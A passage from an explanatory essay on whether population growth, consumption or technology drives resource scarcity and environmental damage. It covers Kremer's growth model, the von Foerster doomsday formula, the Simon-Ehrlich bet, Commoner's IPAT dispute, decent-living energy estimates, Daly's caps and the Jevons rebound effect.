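The second assumption has independent support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries whose land differed in quality for reasons unrelated to their inhabitants. Before 1500, countries with better land or technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

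Kremer tested the growth equation on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. Growth was below 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, about 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and about 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across his 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth, or 62 per cent when Kremer gave long periods more weight.

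Population figures for the Stone Age are guesses. Kremer answers that growth must have been tiny then, whatever the exact numbers, and that his result also holds for the period after 200 BC alone. A more serious problem is that population and its growth rate both rose over time, so something else that was speeding up could explain both. Kremer concedes that for some settings a simple exponential function of the date predicts growth as well as population does, which made his other test more important.

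When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. The regions started with roughly similar technology, and the larger ones presumably held more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus sailed.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
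|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the four |
| The Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without boomerangs or bone tools |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the skill, so a small population may fail to keep the ideas it already has. Kremer calculates that the four larger regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

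The ranking of the regions could also reflect differences in climate, soil, and the plants and animals that people could domesticate, and with only five cases there is no way to separate those differences from the effect of size. Kremer's model also gets the amounts wrong. When he sets it to match the density of the Old World, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual density, and it requires a much stronger effect of population than the million-year data show. A three-line model of 11,500 years cannot fairly be expected to be more precise, and the ranking is still hard to explain if the number of people had no effect at all.

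The obvious objection is that some of the most crowded countries have been poor and have invented little. Kremer allows for this by letting inventiveness rise with income. An extra birth then adds a possible inventor but makes everyone else slightly poorer and so less inventive. With land's share of output at a third, extra people slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income, which seems unlikely. He also warns that the model leaves out exhaustible resources and any ultimate limit to technology, and that population growth could lower incomes in the long run if these were included.

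The model is less encouraging about resources than its admirers sometimes suggest. Technology kept pace with population for thousands of years because population could grow no faster than technology allowed. Consumption per person hardly rose during that time, so the record contains little evidence about what happens when population and consumption per person rise together.

### The formula that gave infinity a date

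In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, reaching back to the time of Christ:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N approaches infinity. Kremer's growth equation gives a curve of almost exactly this shape, with an exponent of 1. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so the doublings come faster as the date approaches.

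The infinite population was presumably a joke, but the argument was serious. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted the optimists' view that technology would keep everybody fed, and concluded that people's descendants would be "squeezed to death". Their remedy was population control, with families of just over two children. So someone who believes that invention will always raise the limit still needs a reason to think that population will stop growing before concluding that population control is unnecessary.

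The formula did well for a while. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that in 1994, about halfway to the date, population was ahead of its prediction. It then failed badly, giving about 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The date passed last month. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the population at about 8.3 billion.

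Kremer's fuller model explains the break. It limits how fast population can grow but not how fast technology can. Once technology grows too fast for population to keep up, income per person begins to rise. Better-off parents tend to have fewer children, because schooling costs more and their time is worth more, so population growth slows. Kremer thus attributes the slowdown to prosperity, while Bradshaw and colleagues attribute it to crowding. Births fell earlier in richer regions, which fits Kremer's account better.

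### What happens when there are fewer people

Once births fell, better technology no longer led to larger populations. More people may still produce more ideas, but the rate of technological progress is not strictly proportional to population. If it were, progress would have sped up enormously after 1950, but productivity growth was steady or falling. The economist Charles Jones proposed in the 1990s that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If so, keeping technology growing at the same rate takes more and more researchers, and the long-run rate depends on how fast population grows, not on how large it is.

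Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what this implies if population shrinks, as it would if the world adopted the birth rates of rich countries. In the simplest version, with ideas no harder to find than before, the growth rate of knowledge falls in step with population. If income per person grows by 1 per cent a year now and population falls by 1 per cent a year, growth is about 1 per cent this year, 0.99 per cent next year, and so on. The whole series adds up to a finite amount:

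final income / present income = e^(g/η)

where g is the present growth rate and η is the rate at which population falls. With both at 1 per cent, the ratio is e, about 2.7, and income never rises above that. When ideas get harder to find at the pace that other studies have measured, final income is only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, since living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. A constant population avoids it. Its income keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas get harder to find.

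Jones also calculates what a society should do if it cares about the ideas that future children would have. Raising births early restores lasting growth. If the society waits until knowledge is growing by only about 0.1 per cent a year, the best policy from then on no longer restores it. Ehrlich and Holdren also call for early action, but to slow population growth, which they argue societies should tackle first because population responds slowly.

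The result assumes that the number of ideas depends on the total number of people. Only a small share of people do research, so a shrinking population could have more researchers for a long time if more of its children received a good education. Jones names other ways that incomes could keep rising as the population falls, including the possibility that automation and artificial intelligence will produce enough ideas. In Jones and Kortum (2022), slides from a conference session on the paper, Samuel Kortum of Yale was not sure he would mind if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than people today.

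Resource use would also fall in Jones's Empty Planet scenario. If population falls by 1 per cent a year while income and technology stand still, resource use falls at the same rate, and all future use adds up to about a hundred years of use at the present rate. Jones's argument therefore supports the claim that fewer people means less technology, but the loss is in living standards, and the argument gives no reason to expect resources to run short.

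Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make a broader case in *After the Spike* (2025). According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from “After the Spike”* (2025), they warn that population would fall by two-thirds every century if the whole world had 1.6 births per woman, roughly the present American rate. Each generation would be about 1.6/2.1, or 76 per cent, as large as the one before, so about a third of the population would remain after four generations. Like Simon, Spears and Geruso value people as the source of progress, and they add that large numbers of customers share the fixed costs of making things. They want population to stabilise rather than grow for ever, and they oppose compelling anyone to have children.

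They also point out that China's air became cleaner after 2013, while its population was still growing, because the government introduced and enforced new rules and closed coal plants. The example shows that a change of method can outweigh modest population growth, but it does not show that more people helped. The remedy also came from regulators, with no price rise to prompt it. Sciubba (2026), in *The Depopulation Panic*, criticises the book for offering little guidance on how to raise births while respecting free choice, and warns that governments that care less about free choice could use its argument to restrict contraception.

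### The bet and the price of metals

If Simon's chain works, the real (inflation-adjusted) price of a resource should fall over long periods even as people use more of it. Prices are therefore this side's main evidence, and in 1980 Simon offered to bet on them. He let Ehrlich choose the resources. Ehrlich, with John Holdren and the physicist John Harte, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data, they put 200 dollars on each metal and bet on whether the five would cost more or less in September 1990, after inflation.

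If the basket of five metals ended up worth more than 1,000 dollars, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was worth less, Ehrlich's group would pay. The Hoover Institution points out that these terms favoured Ehrlich, because his side could lose at most 1,000 dollars, and only if all five metals became free, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. World population grew by nearly 900 million over the decade, but the basket lost 58 per cent of its real value. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

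The bet is a weak test because it covered only five metals over ten years. A slump in one industry can push down a metal's price regardless of how much is left in the ground, and Sabin notes that metal prices had mostly been rising for a decade before 1980, which made a fall more likely. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet with the same five metals from every possible starting year between 1900 and 2008.

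| | Ten-year bets | Twenty-five-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 99 | 84 |
| Ehrlich wins | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade that Simon won was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich in the record. Ehrlich's best ten-year and twenty-five-year periods were the latest, ending in 2008 after a steep rise in commodity prices.

This weakens the legend of the bet more than it weakens Simon's argument. The 99 decades overlap, and the record covers fewer than eleven separate ones. The average return also exaggerates any upward trend. If a price halves and then doubles, it is back where it started, but the average of a 50 per cent loss and a 100 per cent gain is a gain of 25 per cent. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won a single bet over the whole twentieth century. Even at face value, a return of 15 per cent over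 twenty-five years is less than 0.6 per cent a year.

The real price of these metals appears to have swung widely with no strong trend, while the number of people roughly quadrupled. Simon expected prices to fall and Ehrlich expected them to climb steeply, so neither predicted well. But a flat price is nearly as strong evidence as a falling one that technology can substitute for population control, because it means that miners supplied many more people, each using more metal, without the metal becoming much harder to get.

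Pooley and Tupy extended the comparison to fifty commodities, including foods and fuels. Between 1980 and 2017 their average real price fell by about 36 per cent, and the working time needed to buy them fell by about 65 per cent. Working time fell more because wages rose. It is a good measure of what people can afford but a poor measure of scarcity, because a metal's real price can rise while the hours of work needed to buy it fall. The comparison also starts in 1980, the year that was so lucky for Simon. Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich's best twenty-five-year period for the five metals was 1983 to 2008.

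Forecasts of sudden scarcity have a worse record than either man's view of the long run. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, 5,000 dollars that oil, then about 65 dollars a barrel, would average more than 200 dollars in 2010. Sabin reports that it averaged 80 dollars, a real increase of less than 10 per cent.

### What prices leave out

Ehrlich declined to repeat the bet on metals. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a different one, on fifteen trends they expected to get worse over ten years, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, the area of tropical forest and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

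Each side had chosen trends that it was likely to win. Carbon dioxide has risen every year, and a growing population almost guarantees less cropland per person. *Truth Serum*, an essay on these later offers, quotes an analysis finding that Simon would have won on nearly all of his own measures. Life expectancy at birth was 2.6 years higher in 2004 than in 1994, and by 2018 the gain had reached 6.5 years. Food per person also rose. Only the rate of skin cancer went against him. Some of Ehrlich and Schneider's trends were inputs, which can shrink harmlessly if farmers get more from each field. Their trends in damage that builds up, such as carbon dioxide, are harder to dismiss.

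Market prices do not reflect that damage. Simon's chain begins when scarcity raises a price, and a price can rise only if somebody owns the resource and can charge for it. A mining company charges for copper, but nobody charges for the use of the atmosphere, so when its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide runs low, no price rises and no one earns anything by searching for a substitute. The price of copper also leaves out the damage done by mining it, unless a law makes the company pay, so metals could become cheaper every year while the sinks filled up.

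Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner. Sabin finds this ironic, since they improved partly because people like Ehrlich raised the alarm and governments passed laws. Regulation took lead out of petrol, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A tax on pollution would put a price on the sink, and the rest of Simon's chain could then work as he described, since companies would look for cleaner methods to avoid the tax. Many economists who share his faith in markets favour such taxes, though legislators have been slow to pass them.

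### Evidence that could settle it

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as evidence. A report on mineral depletion from IIED, an environment and development institute, contrasts people who see a fixed stock that can only shrink with people who think the stock's size is irrelevant. The second group cares about what society must give up to obtain another tonne. Depletion raises this opportunity cost and technology lowers it, so a metal could become too expensive to use long before it is all mined, or stay cheap for centuries.

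The test for metals is therefore their cost over several full cycles of boom and slump. If the real prices of a wide range of minerals rose for several decades, after miners had had time to open new mines and users to find substitutes, Simon's chain would be failing. Reserves are a less useful test because they include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably, so they grow whenever exploration succeeds or prices rise. A seminar abstract from INET Oxford, an economics institute, reports little sign in reserve figures that any mineral is running out. It also notes that people rarely mine deeper than a few kilometres, though the crust is up to 70 kilometres thick.

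Past prices reflect conditions that can change. Humphreys (2013) argues that larger mines, cheap energy and newly opened mining regions held mineral prices down, and that all three may be weakening. The energy needed to produce a tonne of metal is a more direct test than price of whether technology is offsetting depletion. If it stays level or falls as ores get poorer, technology is at least keeping pace. Humphreys also asks whether the real limit is the planet's capacity to absorb the damage from mining, a question that only measurements of that damage can answer.

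The end of population growth will test the claim that more people produce more ideas. Jones's model implies that productivity growth will slow permanently once the population of the countries that produce ideas begins to shrink. A rise in the share of people who do research could hide this effect for decades, so a test would need to track how much new technology each researcher produces as well as how many researchers there are.

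## The case that consumption and the choice of technology matter more

Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about whether more people make resources scarcer or more plentiful. Other writers think both men paid too much attention to the number of people. Some blame the products and processes that industry chose, and others blame how much rich people consume.

### Commoner's charge against post-war industry

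Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, began arguing in lectures in late 1969 that faulty technology had caused the environmental crisis. He often blamed it for 95 per cent of the crisis and repeated the figure in his popular book *The Closing Circle* (1971).

Commoner started by observing that most American pollution problems had appeared, or become much worse, after the Second World War. According to Time magazine, he calculated that the population had grown by 42 per cent since 1946 while pollution had grown by as much as 2,000 per cent. National output had grown by 126 per cent, so neither population nor output had grown nearly enough to explain the increase in pollution.

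He attributed the extra pollution to new products that did the same job as old ones but caused more damage. A review in The Spectator (1972) describes his example of detergent, which replaced soap. Making the active ingredient takes three times as much energy as making the equivalent soap. It also requires chlorine, whose production releases some mercury. By this account, the switch to detergent would have caused the extra pollution even if nobody had washed more than before.

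If Commoner was right, technology could substitute for population control more easily than Ehrlich supposed, because industry would only have to go back to cleaner processes, many of which it already knew how to use.

### How the blame changes with the method of counting

Ehrlich and Holdren replied that Commoner's formula contradicted his argument. In a footnote he had written pollution as population times production per person times pollution per unit of production, which is the IPAT identity with the terms renamed. Because the factors multiply, the damage from a worse product depends on how many people buy it and how much each of them buys. Population and affluence therefore matter even if neither is growing.

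If population and affluence each grow to 1.5 times their original level while impact per unit of output triples, total impact becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 6.75 times its original level. The increase is therefore 5.75 times the original level, and each row of the table shows a different way to divide it up.

| Method | Population | Affluence | Technology | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor's own rise (0.5, 0.5 and 2) divided by 5.75 | 9% | 9% | 35% | 48% |
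| Each factor's own rise divided by the sum of the three rises | 17% | 17% | 67% | not counted |
| Logarithms | 21% | 21% | 58% | shared out |
| Share of the increase that would vanish if the factor had stayed constant | 39% | 39% | 78% | counted more than once |

The last row adds up to 157 per cent because some of the increase would not have happened if any one of the factors had stayed constant, so it is counted more than once. Technology has the largest share in every row, so Commoner's ranking holds in this example. But population's share ranges from 9 to 39 per cent, and 39 per cent is not negligible.

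His figure of 95 per cent is harder to defend. Dividing 126 by 2,000 gives about 6 per cent, which leaves 94 per cent for technology, close to his figure. But this method attributes to technology all the damage that arose because more people were buying more of the new products. With logarithms, the same two growth figures give technology about 73 per cent. Those figures also describe the pollutants that grew fastest.

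Ehrlich and Holdren also warned against judging by a new product alone. American use of aluminium had risen by over 1,400 per cent since 1940, but much of it replaced steel, and use of the two metals together had risen by only 117 per cent. This is a good objection to alarming figures about a single metal, but it works less well against Commoner's detergent example, because the switch from soap did the damage and a combined total for soap and detergent would hide it.

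Looking back in 1993, Holdren rejected the polite view that everyone in the dispute had been partly right. He argued that one side had to be wrong, because one held that only technology mattered and the other that all three factors did. Holdren was not neutral, but his logic is sound. Commoner could still have been right about what to do. In the example, returning to the old technology cuts impact from 6.75 to 2.25, while returning to the old population cuts it only to 4.5 and would take generations. However, bringing impact back to its original level with technology alone would require processes more than twice as clean as the old ones.

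### The gap between rich and poor consumers

In their 1971 article, Ehrlich and Holdren called the developed countries "the principal culprits" in using up the world's minerals and fuels, and estimated that the United States accounted for 37 per cent of the world's energy use. They concluded that population growth was most serious in rich countries.

Wiedmann and colleagues instead conclude from the same kind of inequality that affluent people must consume less. They accept that better technology is necessary but think it can work only alongside large changes in how people live. The policies they mention include taxes on environmental damage, a maximum income, a guaranteed basic income and shorter working hours. Wiedmann and colleagues belong to a loose "post-growth" movement, whose members want rich countries to stop treating economic growth as a goal. Supporters of "degrowth" want production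 in those countries to shrink.

Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, found that countries' material footprints ranged from 1.7 to 71 tonnes per person a year, with a world average of 12. A material footprint counts all the raw material extracted anywhere to supply what a country consumes. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, put the average for rich countries at 28 tonnes.

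At those rates, a billion more people living as people do in the poorest countries would add about 2 billion tonnes to a world total of 95 billion, while a billion more living as people do in rich countries would add 28 billion. This comparison holds only if the poor stay poor, which hardly anybody wants. If 8.5 billion people each used 28 tonnes, the world would need 240 billion tonnes a year, two and a half times the present amount. Population growth alone would raise present use by only about a tenth, and the rest of the increase would come from higher consumption per person. To keep total use where it is, technology would have to supply the same goods with 40 per cent of the materials.

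### What a decent life requires

Post-growth writers say this calculation sets the wrong target, because people can live well on much less than the rich now use. To find out how much less, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, began with a list of things people need. The list includes 15 square metres of floor space per person, a fridge, a cooker and a laptop for each household of four, a phone for everyone over ten, schools, hospitals, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

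They then multiplied each quantity by the energy that the best available technology needs to supply it. Twenty litres of hot water a day, for example, is 7,300 litres a year. Heating a litre takes 96 to 220 kilojoules, depending mostly on the climate, so hot water takes between 0.7 and 1.6 gigajoules a year. (A gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol.) The whole list, including the energy for building houses and making goods, came to an average of 15.3 gigajoules per person a year. For the roughly 9.7 billion people they expected in 2050, that is 149 exajoules (149 billion gigajoules) a year, over 60 per cent below present use.

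The result depends on strict assumptions. The model replaces every building in the world with an efficient new one, gives everybody the same, and leaves out the cost. The study therefore also includes scenarios that allow smaller households, more floor space, more meat and more flying, or less advanced technology.

| Assumptions | Energy per person per year |
|---|---|
| Best technology, minimum consumption | 15 gigajoules |
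| Best technology, more generous consumption | 24 gigajoules |
| Less advanced technology, minimum consumption | 26 gigajoules |
| Less advanced technology, more generous consumption | about 40 gigajoules |
| Actual world average, 2015 | 55 gigajoules |
| Actual average in rich countries, 2018 | 154 gigajoules |

The effects of the two relaxations multiply, as the factors did in the dispute over pollution. Together they bring the total for 2050 to just under 400 exajoules, compared with the 418 the world used in 2019. So nearly 10 billion people could live decently on about as much energy as people use now, but the large saving requires both very good technology and considerable restraint.

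Hickel and Sullivan extended the method to materials. They estimated that, to meet the standard, 8.5 billion people would need 28 to 40 billion tonnes of materials a year, or 29 to 42 per cent of present use, and 30 to 44 per cent of present energy use. The lower figure for materials assumes vegetarian diets and a shift of about half of all car travel to public transport. They stress that the standard is a minimum, which most people have not yet reached, and that the rest of present resource use could support better lives.

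Much of that remainder disappears if some people take more than others. For the poorest tenth of a country to reach the floor, the average has to be well above it, an effect Millward-Hopkins (2022) explored in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*. By the 2025 study's formula, a country about as equal as Norway needs an average of 1.5 times the floor, and a very unequal one needs three times. India's floor is 20.5 gigajoules per person, so with its present inequality it needs an average of about 38, but it uses only 17.

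The 2025 study estimates that the worldwide minimum is 22 gigajoules per person a year with widely used technology, and that the necessary average is 43 with present inequality inside countries. A population of 10 billion would therefore need 220 exajoules a year if energy were shared equally, about half of present use, or 430 with present inequality, slightly more than the world uses now. Population matters much more in the unequal case, where having 8 billion people instead of 10 would save 86 exajoules, a fifth of present use.

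The trend is also moving away from this plan. About half of all countries fall short of what they need, and energy and material use per person have grown four times faster in the countries that already have enough. At current rates, India would meet its energy requirement only after 2050, and Bangladesh only after 2080. The study uses per-person figures and leaves out future population change. This omission matters most where population is growing fast, because total supply there has to rise quickly just to keep each person's share constant.

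### Capping total use

If a society knows how much it can safely use, it could set that amount by law. Herman Daly, then an economist at Louisiana State University, proposed this in the 1970s as part of what he called a steady-state economy. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, defined it as an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, both maintained with as small a flow of raw materials and waste as possible. He called this flow throughput. People's lives can still improve, because

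service / throughput = (service / stock) × (stock / throughput).

If tables last forty years instead of ten, people can keep the same number in use with a quarter of the wood, which quadruples the ratio of tables to wood used. Better-designed tables would raise the other ratio, the service each table provides.

Daly wanted governments to limit the yearly extraction of each basic resource and auction permits to extract it. His *Ten Point Policy Summary for Steady-State Economy* explains that the cap keeps use within what nature can supply or absorb, the auction raises money to redistribute, and trade in the permits directs resources to their most valuable uses.

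Daly did not trust prices alone to limit resource use. Simon expected shortages to end because higher prices make people switch materials, as when copper becomes expensive and they use something else. But in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania* (1974), Daly argued that nothing can replace resources in general, and that nobody can raise the price of everything relative to income, because each person's price is another person's income. This argument is weaker than he thought, because a government can tax all raw materials and use the money to cut taxes on wages, which makes resources more expensive relative to labour. Daly's own ten points include a tax shift of this kind. The better argument for a cap is that it fixes the quantity of resources used, while the effect of a tax depends on how people respond.

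Fixing the quantity also stops the rebound effect. Suppose a country caps copper use at 100,000 tonnes a year and its factories learn to make the same goods with 20 per cent less. Without a cap, the goods would become cheaper, people would buy more of them, and some of the saving would be lost. With the cap, factories can make up to 25 per cent more goods, but they cannot use more than 100,000 tonnes of copper. Copper use does not fall either, unless the government lowers the cap. The cap also covers only copper used in that country, so factories might switch to aluminium or move abroad.

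Alcott (2018), in *The Easy Way Out of Rebound Effects*, applies the same reasoning to population. A smaller population lowers demand and prices, so the remaining people can consume more. Alcott concludes that neither population reduction nor voluntary frugality works on its own. This goes too far, because lower prices normally also lead some mines to close, so the remaining people would not consume all of the resources saved. But Alcott is right to warn that the benefit of a smaller population may be less than proportional to the reduction.

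Under a binding cap, population no longer affects total use, but it still affects how much each person gets. If the world capped extraction at 50 billion tonnes, about half the present amount, 8 billion people would have 6.25 tonnes each and 10 billion would have 5. Technology that got 25 per cent more from each tonne would make up the difference. Without that improvement, 5 tonnes each would be barely above the 2025 study's minimum of 4.6 and well below the 8.4 it gives as necessary with present inequality.

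### Licences to have children

A cap on resources doesn't limit how many people must share them, so Daly also wanted a limit on births. He took the method from the economist Kenneth Boulding, who had proposed a market in birth licences in 1964. Boulding suggested giving each young woman certificates for about 2.2 children, just enough to replace the population. The certificates would come in units of a tenth of a child, and she could sell them or buy more. According to the slides *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, he seriously thought that only such a system could solve the population problem with "the minimum of social control".

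The control is still compulsory, since a woman without enough certificates could not legally have a child. Daly expected the scheme to make incomes more equal, but that depends on the price. If licences are expensive, poor families sell them to rich ones, gaining money but having fewer children. If they are cheap, poor families who want more children buy them, and the money goes to the rich. In a country with fewer than two births per woman, there would be more licences than people wanted, so they would cost almost nothing and the scheme would have little effect.

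Lianos (2018), in *Steady state economy at optimal population size*, thinks that a constant population is not enough and wants the world's population to fall to about 3 billion, with families having fewer than two children on average until then. Population campaigners have also welcomed the post-growth movement. Nater (2026), in *Are we awakening from the infinite growth delusion?*, says that societies should stabilise both population and consumption. Caps on consumption and limits on births are therefore largely compatible, although many post-growth writers say little about births.

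### Whether people would accept limits

People in poor countries want more than the basics, including cars, larger homes and holidays, and a limit that rich countries set after becoming rich looks unfair to them. Post-growth writers answer that rich countries should make room by using less, but both groups are now using more. The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) warns that world resource extraction could rise by 60 per cent between 2020 and 2060 without urgent action. Construction and transport are the leading causes of rising demand, and poor countries need more of both.

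Rich voters have given little sign that they would accept strict limits. Kelly (2024), in *A panacea to unsustainable consumption?*, reviewed the research on resource caps and found no example of a cap on a mineral. Governments do cap carbon emissions in Europe, sulphur in the United States and fish catches in New Zealand, but they tend to set carbon caps leniently to protect important industries. Kelly thinks a single cap on all materials would be almost impossible to enforce, because no state can track everything that moves through its economy. A cap on one resource is more practical if officials can measure that resource at the mine or the port. Some supporters of caps also worry that experts and authoritarian governments would end up deciding what everyone may use.

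Another objection is that the energy needed for a decent life may rise as new goods become basic needs, as laptops and mobile phones have since 1985. Past estimates offer some reassurance. A 1985 estimate, which Millward-Hopkins and colleagues discuss in their 2020 study, put the requirement at about 30 gigajoules per person. Their own estimate is half that, even though it includes computers and phone networks. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies counted, but better technology has probably lowered the energy needed for a decent life faster than new needs have raised it.

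*The case against degrowth* recommends putting more effort into invention than into persuading people to want less. It argues that campaigning for lower consumption achieves little or even does harm, while research on clean technology does more good. Cheaper solar panels cut emissions even in countries whose voters would never accept limits on consumption. But they don't reduce the land used to raise beef, and changing what people eat may do that faster than new technology.

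A useful test of Commoner's position is what happens to a pollutant when a country replaces the process that produces it while population and income keep growing. If the pollutant falls and stays low for decades, the choice of technology was the main problem in that case. The test has to cover many pollutants, including those without an easy substitute.

Models cannot settle whether people can live well on 20 gigajoules each, because a model only adds up the energy needed for a list of items its makers chose. According to the 2020 study, no country yet achieves good social outcomes within environmental limits. Good evidence would be a country that provides everything on the list at about 20 to 40 gigajoules per person, including imports, and whose people do not leave for richer places when they can. One proposed cap would limit Finland's households to a material footprint of 8 tonnes per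 person. If Finland tried it, the result to watch would be whether the government that enforced it won the next election.

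## Whether efficiency gains are cancelled by rising demand

Technology may offset less growth in resource use than expected, because efficiency gains make using resources cheaper. If a new engine burns 20 per cent less fuel per kilometre, its owner will burn 20 per cent less fuel by driving the same distance. But each kilometre now costs less, so the owner may drive further. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that is lost because people and firms increase their use in this way. At 100 per cent, a more efficient engine saves no fuel. Above 100 per cent, it raises total fuel use, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

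### Jevons and Scottish iron

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons examined how long Britain's coal would last. He rejected the common expectation that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically means using less of it.

William Stanley Jevons reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of furnaces multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmasters make more profit and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved. Even if that does not happen within the iron trade, cheap iron stimulates other industries that burn coal.

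Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and Jevons remarked that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". On a bushel of coal, an average engine of 1769 could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot, James Watt's engine of 1776 could raise 21.6 million pounds, and the average Cornish engine of 1830 could raise 43 million. With each improvement, engines became worth using for jobs that horses, wind or water had done more cheaply.

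Jevons's best figures come from Scotland, where ironmasters had burned seven tons of coal for each ton of iron. After they began heating the air blown into the furnace, they needed only two tons or a little more. Iron output rose from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 in 1863, and by his figures the coal used to make it rose almost ninefold, from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000.

This compares coal use before and after the hot blast, but the rebound depends on how much coal Scotland would have burned in 1863 without it. Scottish iron output had already nearly doubled between 1820 and 1830. If it had kept growing at that rate in the old furnaces, Scotland would have made about 300,000 tons of iron in 1863 and burned about 2.1 million tons of coal. Actual coal use was about a tenth higher. On this assumption, the hot blast backfired slightly, and most of the ninefold rise in coal use would have happened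 without it. If the assumed growth rate were slightly higher, the hot blast would have saved a little coal.

Jevons also doubted that anything could replace coal. He calculated that the Dowlais ironworks in Wales would need 1,000 large windmills to match its steam engines. British coal output peaked in 1913, and *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Fix, 2024) reports that it is now lower than in 1700. Fix thinks this proves Jevons right about exhaustion, but oil, gas and imported coal also took over much of the market. Britain eventually burned less coal because it found the substitutes Jevons had doubted.

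### The rebound formula

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines the rebound as

R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

If engineers expect a new boiler to save 100 units of gas and it saves 70, the rebound effect, R, is 30 per cent. R is negative if people save more than the engineers expected.

In a direct rebound, the simplest kind, people use more of the service that has become cheaper. If S is the amount of an energy service, such as kilometres driven, and ε is efficiency in kilometres per litre, fuel use is E = S/ε. If a litre costs p, the fuel for one kilometre costs p/ε. The size of the price elasticity of demand for the service, η, is the percentage by which people increase their use of it when its price falls by 1 per cent.

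Now suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The price of a kilometre falls by about 1 per cent, so people drive η per cent further, and fuel use changes by η − 1 per cent. The expected saving was 1 per cent and the actual saving is 1 − η per cent, so

R = 1 − (1 − η)/1 = η.

The direct rebound therefore equals the size of the price elasticity. This is exact for small improvements and assumes that drivers respond to better efficiency as they do to cheaper fuel.

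If a driver uses 1,000 litres of fuel a year and the car becomes 1 per cent more efficient, the expected saving is 10 litres. With an elasticity of 0.2, the driver goes 0.2 per cent further, which uses 2 litres. The actual saving is 8 litres, so the rebound is 20 per cent.

Suppose people in a poor town can afford very little light and their elasticity is 1.5. The town uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for lighting, and its lamps become 1 per cent more efficient. People use 1.5 per cent more light, so electricity use rises by 0.5 per cent, to 1,005 kilowatt-hours. The expected saving was 10 kilowatt-hours, but use rose by 5, so the rebound is 150 per cent. If lamps became four times as efficient, the town would use eight times as much light and twice as much electricity, whereas the driver would use about a third as much fuel if the car improved by the same factor.

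An efficiency gain reduces energy use only if the price elasticity of demand for the service is below 1. At exactly 1, people spend the same amount on the service whatever it costs, so energy use doesn't change, and above 1 it rises.

### What households do

*Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) reviews the statistical studies of households in rich countries. It gives a best guess of the effect for each service and a level of confidence in each guess.

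| Service | Range of estimates | Best guess | Studies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car travel | 3–87% | 10–30% | 17 | High |
| Heating | 0.6–60% | 10–30% | 9 | Medium |
| Air conditioning | 1–26% | 1–26% | 2 | Low |
| Other services | 0–41% | under 20% | 3 | Low |

Rich countries keep most of the direct saving, and Sorrell and colleagues suspect that even these estimates of the rebound are too high. People who expect to drive a lot have a reason to buy an efficient car, so efficient cars would cover more kilometres even if nobody drove more because of the lower fuel cost. Many of the studies do not separate this effect from the rebound.

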